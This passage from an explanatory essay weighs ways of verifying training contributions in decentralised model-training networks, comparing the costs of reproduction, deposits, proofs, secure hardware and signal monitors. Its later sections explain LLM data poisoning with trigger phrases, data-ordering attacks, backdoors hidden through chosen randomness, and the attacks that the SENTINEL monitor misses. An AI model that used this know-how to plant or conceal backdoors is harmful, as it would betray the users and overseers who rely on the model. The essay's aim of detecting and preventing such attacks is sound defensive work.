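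Widely spaced checkpoints save computation too. In the same calculation, with five reproducers each checking 5% of the steps, total computation is 16.5 times that of unverified training if they compare results after every step, but 1.143 times if they compare after every 2,000 steps. They repeat the same number of steps in both cases. The difference comes from loading checkpoints, checking hashes and computing extra gradients for each comparison.

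Holding an update until it has been reproduced also adds delay. If a contributor trained for an hour, a reproducer with similar hardware needs another hour to repeat the work, and the network has to wait for the slowest member of the committee. Intermediate checkpoints can shorten the wait. If the contributor committed to a checkpoint for every minute of training, sixty nodes could each repeat a different minute at the same time. The total computation is the same, but the check takes one minute plus the time to download a checkpoint. On a slow connection, the download would account for most of the delay.

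### What the published figures measure

| Method | Reported cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | at least twice the computation | two parties each do all the work |
| RepOps | 67% more training time | 1-billion-parameter Llama, one A100, 32-bit numbers |
| OVIG | 14.3% more computation | five reproducers check 5% of a modelled million-step run |
| RTTD | 40% more training steps | two extra servers repeat 9 of 45 sub-runs |
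| Training Witnesses | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2-billion-parameter model, two H100s, 1% of steps repeated |

The methods can't be ranked by these numbers because Verde's figure includes a full second run, while RepOps's covers only the slowdown of a single run. Using both on an A100 would take about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much GPU time as ordinary training. On an older T4 graphics card, where RepOps made the same Llama model take 374% longer to train, it would take about 9.5 times as much. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with standard software using 32-bit numbers. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so the slowdown compared with their usual practice would probably be greater.

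OVIG's 14.3% overhead is lower than the 25% that the simple formula predicts for five reproducers each repeating 5% of the run. From Su and colleagues' figures, replaying a step appears to have taken a little over half as long as the original step. The 14.3% excludes the honest runs on several types of GPU that set the tolerance. If the committee checks 10% of the run, the overhead rises to 28.4%.

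Srivastava and colleagues use a rounding log to make results match, which slows training less than RepOps does. Arun and colleagues quote a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.4 times for GPT-2, but also 18 MB of log for every training step. That comes to 1.8 TB over 100,000 steps. Su and colleagues calculate that checking with such a log would add 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG does.

Exact repeatability adds less overhead when everyone has the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Each GPU in that setup processes its own examples. If several GPUs share the calculations within each layer, they must exchange much more data, and the available settings for making those exchanges repeatable reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

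Large developers have adopted repeatable software for their own reasons. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote GPU programs whose output doesn't depend on an example's position in a batch, partly to make debugging easier. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the overhead of a similar method, from 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's version to 34.35%, when running a finished model rather than training one. This work shows that it is practical for a company to make its own machines repeatable. Volunteers with many types of GPU need something closer to RepOps, or to the software behind OPEN-1B, which made training about five times slower.

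### Letting the trainer do the checking

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, repeats steps on the trainer's own GPUs, so no checkpoints are sent to strangers. At every step, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result to get a short fingerprint. It records this fingerprint with those of the optimiser's state and the data, and only then chooses at random whether to repeat the step. In the performance tests, it repeated 1% of steps.

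Repeating 1% of the steps can explain only about one percentage point of the 19% slowdown. Most of the rest presumably comes from computing fingerprints and copying the model's state. The test conditions were also favourable, because the two GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data and the software could do its copying during that time.

The low cost depends on trusting the attestor, a program that signs the record. It runs on the trainer's machine, inside a small virtual computer whose code Liu and Sharma have scrambled. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code, or change it without invalidating the record. If a trainer extracted the signing keys, it could sign a convincing record of training that never happened. This is a strong assumption in an open network, where a dishonest trainer owns the computer and can study the program for as long as it likes.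 The design also allows a cryptographic proof instead of the scrambled program, but Liu and Sharma chose scrambling because it is faster.

### The price of catching one bad step

RTTD compares models trained by several servers, so the customer pays for extra training. Suppose the customer divides a run into 45 sub-runs and has two extra servers repeat nine of them. This adds 9 × 2 / 45, or 40%, to the original number of training steps. If the main server tampers with a single step, the chance that this step falls in a repeated sub-run is 9/45, or 20%. Raising that chance to 80% would mean repeating 36 sub-runs, which would add 160%.

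The second extra server doubles the computation needed for checking but leaves the chance of detection at 20%, because both extra servers repeat the same sub-runs. The customer needs the second one because they can't tell from a difference between two models which server cheated. More servers make the comparison more reliable, but with 16 in total, repeating the same nine sub-runs would add 300% to the computation for training.

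Comparing the models also takes computation. Jia and colleagues count each comparison as $D/3$ training steps, where $D$ is the number of batches it uses, because running a batch through a model takes about a third as much computation as training on it. In their example, the full run has about 90,000 steps. If $D$ is 100, comparing three servers' models after each of the nine sub-runs adds 900 steps, or 1%. With sixteen servers, there are 120 pairs to compare instead of three, so the comparisons add 36,000 steps, or 40%.

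Jia and colleagues regard the 20% as a worst case, since later training may erase a backdoor that the attacker doesn't reinforce. If the attacker has to tamper with three different sub-runs, the chance that the customer repeats at least one of them is about 50%.

### How large a deposit has to be

A network that checks only a sample can discourage cheating by taking a deposit. Suppose a cheat gains $G$ if nobody notices and loses the deposit $D$ if the network catches it, which happens with probability $p$. Cheating loses money on average when

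$$(1-p)G - pD < 0, \quad \text{or} \quad D > \frac{G(1-p)}{p}$$

For a gain of 100 coins and a 5% chance of detection, the deposit must exceed 1,900 coins.

Su and colleagues worked out how the deposit for OVIG depends on the share of the run that the committee checks:

| Share checked | Extra computation | Committee's bill | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
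| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

A large deposit is a cheaper way than a large sample to deter someone who only wants to save money. At 5% annual interest, locking up 1,900 coins for a month costs an honest contributor about 8 coins. If the job costs 100 coins to run, having three reproducers each check 20% of it instead of 5% would cost another 45 coins. But a volunteer with one gaming computer may not have 1,900 coins, and a larger deposit makes each false rejection more expensive.

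The deposits in the table are also small because the assumed gain is small. Each one equals the committee's bill plus about $24 divided by the share checked, so it deters someone who stands to gain about $24. If a successful backdoor were worth $10,000 to an attacker, a 5% chance of detection would require a deposit of $190,000.

An attacker who values sabotage more than money can treat lost deposits as an expense. With a 5% chance of detection, the attacker fails an average of 0.05/0.95 times before succeeding. At 1,900 coins per failure, one success costs an average of 100 coins, the same as the $G$ used to set the deposit. The deposit therefore won't deter anyone who values a successful attack at more than 100 coins. Su and colleagues exclude such attackers by assuming that all participants try to maximise their expected payoff under the network's rules. Banning an attacker after the first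 failure helps only if the attacker can't return under another name, and even then the first attempt has a 95% chance of success. To stop a saboteur, a network has to repeat much more of the work or use a different kind of check.

### Proofs instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which others can check without seeing the private data behind it. It would remove the need for an honest committee and suit hospitals that can't share their scans. But Arun and colleagues write that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. For a network with 125 million weights, they put the time to prove one training step at about 15 minutes. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 104 days.

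Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a higher estimate of the overhead for the largest models, about 500,000 times. Current systems also convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU did. Proving only a random sample of steps reduces the overhead but weakens the check. If one step in ten million were proven, the added computation would be only 5%, but most training runs would contain no proven step.

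One proposed design would prove randomly chosen steps in the GPU's own arithmetic. Its designers expect it to add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs and think a usable prototype would take about 36 months. The cost estimate covers making the run repeatable, recording fingerprints and storing weights, but not producing the proofs. It also depends on storage that a volunteer is unlikely to have. For a model with 405 billion weights, storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 TB. Nobody has built the system, and its designers list 13 unsolved problems.

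### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign a statement of which program ran there, so other nodes can rely on the result without repeating the computation.

Recent GPUs can do this with little loss of speed, at least when running trained models. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% drop in throughput on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a drop of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai.

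Many volunteers have older cards. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the A100 and the RTX 4090 have no such protection, and combines a secure main processor with an ordinary GPU instead. The GPU computes the gradients, while the processor keeps the official copy of the model and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work. This added an overhead of 4.4% to 14.9% to differentially private training, which adds noise to gradients to protect the people in the data. Training language models entirely inside the secure processor was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower. So even with secure hardware, the practical option was to recompute a sample, which the secure processor did in place of an honest committee.

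The network then relies on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and on owners being unable to break into their own machines. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in secure hardware are still open to some attacks.

### Watching signals instead of repeating work

SENTINEL, published in March 2026, is meant for networks that split a model's layers between machines. Duplicating all the work there would take up half of the network's resources. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead place trusted verifier nodes between the layers, where they inspect the signals passing from one machine to the next. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals:

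$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average signal from the machines that hold the same layers, and $m_t$ is the running average after step $t$. The verifier flags a machine if its signal is unusually far from the running average by any of four measures. It bans the machine immediately if the difference is extreme, and otherwise after five violations. These checks take so little computation that a verifier doesn't need a GPU.

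In one test with 128 machines, a quarter were malicious and sent zeros instead of their results. Without monitoring, the model's loss ended at 11.76. SENTINEL banned all the attackers within about seven steps of their first false signal, and the loss ended at 3.81, about the same as in a run with no attack. In a larger test, 176 machines trained a 4-billion-parameter model under a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

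The low overhead depends on conditions that an open network may not meet. The verifiers, the machines that hold the first and last layers, and most of the machines at every stage in between must be honest. The experiments also began with 1,000 steps without attacks so that the verifiers could establish a baseline for normal signals.

SENTINEL also caught none of the malicious machines that reversed the gradients they passed back or flipped some of the signs at random. The loss in those runs ended between 3.89 and 3.99, about as high as with no monitoring. A verifier that recomputed the gradients would have detected the wrong signs, but it would have needed a GPU.

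## Whether agreement shows that an update is correct

If every reproducer gets the contributor's result, this is good evidence that the declared recipe produces that result. The recipe is everything the contributor declared, including the starting checkpoint, data, code and seed. If the recipe is harmful, honest reproducers will get the same harmful model and their reports will agree.

Suppose contributors submit 100 updates. Ninety are good. Six come from bad recipes that the contributors followed exactly, and four are false reports from people who didn't do the declared work. A re-run that catches 95% of false reports lets through an average of 0.2 of them, along with all six bad recipes. The share of accepted updates that are bad is then

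$$\frac{6 + 0.2}{90 + 6 + 0.2} \approx 6.4\%$$

With no check, 10% of accepted updates would be bad, and a perfect re-run would reduce that to 6 in 96, or 6.25%. Once the re-run is this good, making it stricter achieves almost nothing, and the network should put its effort into examining recipes. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they would probably shift, since an attacker who can't get a false report accepted has a reason to try a bad recipe.

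### Poisoned data

The simplest bad recipe contains a few harmful training examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few are enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish.

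With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger and ordinary text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each combination of model and data with three different seeds, and the attack still worked. Reproducers who chose their own seeds and shuffled the data themselves would therefore also get backdoored models and report that the update was sound.

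Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to help either. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would need to read nearly two million for a 95% chance.

### A harmful order

A contributor can also do damage with genuine data by choosing the order of the batches. For example, a weight might start at 0, with one batch pulling it towards 1 and another towards −1. If each step moves the weight halfway to its target, the first order gives 0.5 and then −0.25, while the reverse order gives −0.5 and then 0.25. The same data produce different final weights because the later batch has more influence.

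Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general form. After $N$ steps with learning rate $\varepsilon$, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \varepsilon \sum_{j} \nabla L_j + \varepsilon^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} \nabla\nabla L_j \, \nabla L_k$$

where $\nabla L_j$ is the gradient for batch $j$ at the starting weights and $\nabla\nabla L_j$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches came earlier, and an attacker can choose an order that makes it harmful.

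In tests of the attack, changing only the order of the batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the images into different batches reduced it to 31% or less. But reordering whole batches barely affected a program that sorted news stories by topic.

They also planted a backdoor without altering any image, by filling batches with genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. On average, the trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. Results varied a good deal between runs.

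An exact re-run would repeat the harmful data order and confirm the result. A looser check might do better. In the backdoor check RTTD, every server shuffles the data itself, so the honest servers would not follow the attacker's order. Jia and colleagues expect a model trained on a specially chosen order to stand out from models trained on random batches.

### Randomness chosen for a purpose

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trainer can hide a backdoor through the choice of these numbers alone, without altering the data or the training algorithm.

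One of their constructions uses a classifier whose first layer is random and never changes during training. For an input $x$, each unit in that layer computes

$$\cos(2\pi \, r \cdot x)$$

where $r$ is a list of random numbers. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, explain a simple version of the trick. The attacker picks a secret direction $s$ and draws every $r$ so that $r \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number. If $r \cdot x$ is 0.2 and $r \cdot s$ is 3, adding $s$ to the input changes the product from 0.2 to 3.2, and the cosine stays the same. This happens in every unit, so the classifier treats $x$ and $x + s$ as identical even if they are very different.

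Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor lets the attacker change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a company that trains a bank's loan model could sell rejected applicants the slight edits to their applications that would get them approved. They proved that nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

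The proof covers two simple kinds of model, not large language models, and it assumes that the attacker can choose the random numbers directly. A contributor who uploads a file of starting weights can do this, but one who can only pick a short seed for a standard generator would have to try many seeds in the hope of finding a useful one.

### Who should choose the seed and the order

The network can prevent both attacks by choosing the seed and the data order itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the checker should supply the randomness, or that several servers should generate it jointly with a coin-tossing procedure that is safe if at least one server is honest. Alternatively, the trainer could prove that it drew the random numbers properly. A decentralised network could derive the randomness from the hash of a later block, as in the draws that select reproducers.

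As in those draws, the contributor must commit to the data and code before learning the order, and must accept the first result. Someone who knew the order in advance could arrange the dataset to suit it.

This works well when the contributor supplies only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise is much harder to protect, and the network relies on contributors' expertise when they select data or write training code. Souly's poisoned documents, for example, would be just as effective if the network had drawn the order of the training data.

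Taking the randomness away from contributors does, however, limit the backdoors they can plant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn a rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker gains nothing by picking a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model can't learn it either. In tests on four language models, neither attacker nor defender did better than guessing on a rule of this kind.

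The theorem doesn't cover backdoors hidden in the training randomness or written directly into the weights. Drawing the seed rules out the first kind and re-running the training exposes the second, which pushes an attacker towards backdoors that a defender can, in principle, reconstruct. In practice, the defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make these hard to find.

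### Matching software builds

Software distributors have a similar check. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a file of machine instructions that people mostly can't read. In a reproducible build, several people compile the same source code separately and compare the files bit for bit. A match is good evidence that the file came from that source code, but it doesn't show that the source code is safe, because a backdoor in the source code would be in every matching file.

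A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, an undated forum discussion, wrote that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, rebuilds its packages before shipping them, but that nobody would retrain open models such as OLMo or Pythia for the same purpose. The participant argued that retraining costs money and doesn't produce an identical model. The objection about identical models is out of date, since OPEN-1B's developers made every step of its training exactly repeatable.

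A program can contain a backdoor that doesn't appear in its source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, describes a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and, when compiling it, adds both of these behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace of them from the source. Everyone who compiles the password program with this compiler gets the same file, including the backdoor.

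Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered this with a second compiler. The checker compiles the first compiler's source code with it, then compiles the same source code again with the resulting program. The two compilers may produce different machine instructions, but a program compiled correctly by either should behave the same. The second round should therefore produce exactly the same file as the original compiler does when it compiles itself. Thompson's attack would show up as a mismatch unless someone had corrupted both compilers in a compatible way. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

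The shared software library in a training network poses the same problem as Thompson's compiler. A backdoor or bug in it would reach every node, and each honest re-run would reproduce it. The closest equivalent to Wheeler's test would be to re-run updates with a second library, written separately, that adds numbers in the same order and rounds them by the same rules. Honest results from the two libraries would then match exactly, so the network could use different software without having to allow for small differences in the results.

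### Why independent programs fail together

Separately written programs can still contain the same mistake. Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write versions independently and taking a vote among the outputs. As a shortcut for testing, some also proposed running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the answer is right whenever they agree.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption behind this. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 programs. Each had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more.

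Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the average suggests. One program failed on 323 of the million tests, and the same program from the other university failed on all 323 too. This second program failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect only about 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 joint failures.

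About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had shown. The original paper covered one small problem and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

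Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why independent work doesn't lead to independent failures. Let $q(x)$ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is $q(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \text{Var}(q)$$

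The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. A program then fails 0.5% of the time on average, so independent failures would coincide 0.0025% of the time. The true rate is 1% × 0.25, or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

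In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, a system that would need five programs if they failed independently needed 17 when some inputs were harder than others. Adding programs can also make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a vote of three programs is wrong on it 64.8% of the time, and a vote of five 68.3%. These figures come from assumed levels of difficulty, but they show how badly a majority vote can do when most programmers share a misconception.

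Honest reproducers usually have much more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. They run the same library, often on chips from the same manufacturer, and measure success on the same test set. If some of the test text has leaked into the training data, a code change that helps the model memorise will look like an improvement to every reproducer, whatever the seed. Checks that require bit-for-bit agreement are the most exposed to shared errors, because they make all the nodes follow the same arithmetic.

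### AI-written versions

AI agents make it easy to produce several versions of a program, so a network could ask each reproducer to have an agent rewrite a contributor's change from its description. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems and three programming languages in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

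Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused 10,469 of the 18,597 failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged 173. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting removed the worst individual errors, but errors that the programs shared remained.

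Using different AI models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. If reproducers all asked the same popular model to rewrite a change, their agreement would be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

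### What differences between reproducers add

Supporters of reproduction can reply that a network can choose reproducers that differ from one another. Suppose each reproducer has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of fault, and half of that risk comes from a flaw in its library. If three reproducers use the same library, the chance that all three miss the fault is about 5%, and adding more reproducers with that library will hardly reduce it. If one of the three uses a second library with unrelated flaws, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

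Littlewood and Miller showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that, in theory, programs written by two different methods can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. This can happen when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A network should therefore look for reproducers with different weaknesses, not just different owners.

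But variety also makes honest participants' results differ. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, changing the data order moved the final weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU did, so a tolerance wide enough for shuffled data could easily hide a small, precise change.

| What differs | What it may expose | Effect on honest results |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | hardware faults | small rounding differences |
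| Library | bugs or backdoors in shared software | none if the arithmetic is identical, otherwise rounding differences |
| Seed and data order | chosen randomness, a harmful order | large differences in the weights |
| Test text | gains limited to one text | scores vary with the sample |
| Training data | poisoned or leaked examples | large differences that are hard to interpret |

A network can combine different levels of variety. Some reproducers can repeat an update exactly, to check the contributor's calculation. One or two others can train from the same checkpoint with a different library, seed and data order, and compare how the models behave. Since honest runs of the second kind vary so much, a mismatch there should lead to closer inspection, not automatic rejection or a fine.

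For changes to the training code, it is worth using a second library as well as fresh seeds, because changing the seed won't reveal a bug that affects every run.

### Tests of the data and of behaviour

Inspecting the data is more useful alongside a re-run, because otherwise a contributor could show inspectors clean data and train on something else. It is safest if contributors train only on data the network has already approved, and the network holds new data as it holds updates. Random sampling would miss 250 documents, so software has to scan every document, for example for unusual phrases that keep appearing before the same kind of text. A careful attacker could vary the wording, so it also matters where the data came from and who could have edited them.

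A model's behaviour needs separate tests. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, so specialised scanners look for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that pushes a classifier towards each possible answer, and flags the model if one answer needs an unusually small change. Jia and colleagues found that it missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the poisoned images at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. If the network fixed the learning rate, a re-run would expose the lower rate, but an attacker might weaken the signal in another way, such as using fewer poisoned images.

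Behavioural tests cannot detect some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a hidden check to a finished model so that it misbehaves only when the input carries a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Further training may not remove the backdoor. But re-running the declared training would give the original weights, which would reveal the alteration.

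The network can also try to disable undetected backdoors. One method adds random noise to each input and combines the model's answers, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that the defender must know roughly how large a change the attacker will make. Another is to continue training on clean data. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, the backdoor weakened only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

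Even an imperfect test of recipes would help in the example of the 100 updates. Suppose tests of data and behaviour catch half of the six bad recipes but none of the false reports, and wrongly reject 2% of good updates. With these tests alone, 7.4% of accepted updates would be bad. Adding a re-run that catches 95% of false reports would lower this to 3.5%, compared with 6.25% for a perfect re-run alone. The network would lose about two of its 90 good updates.
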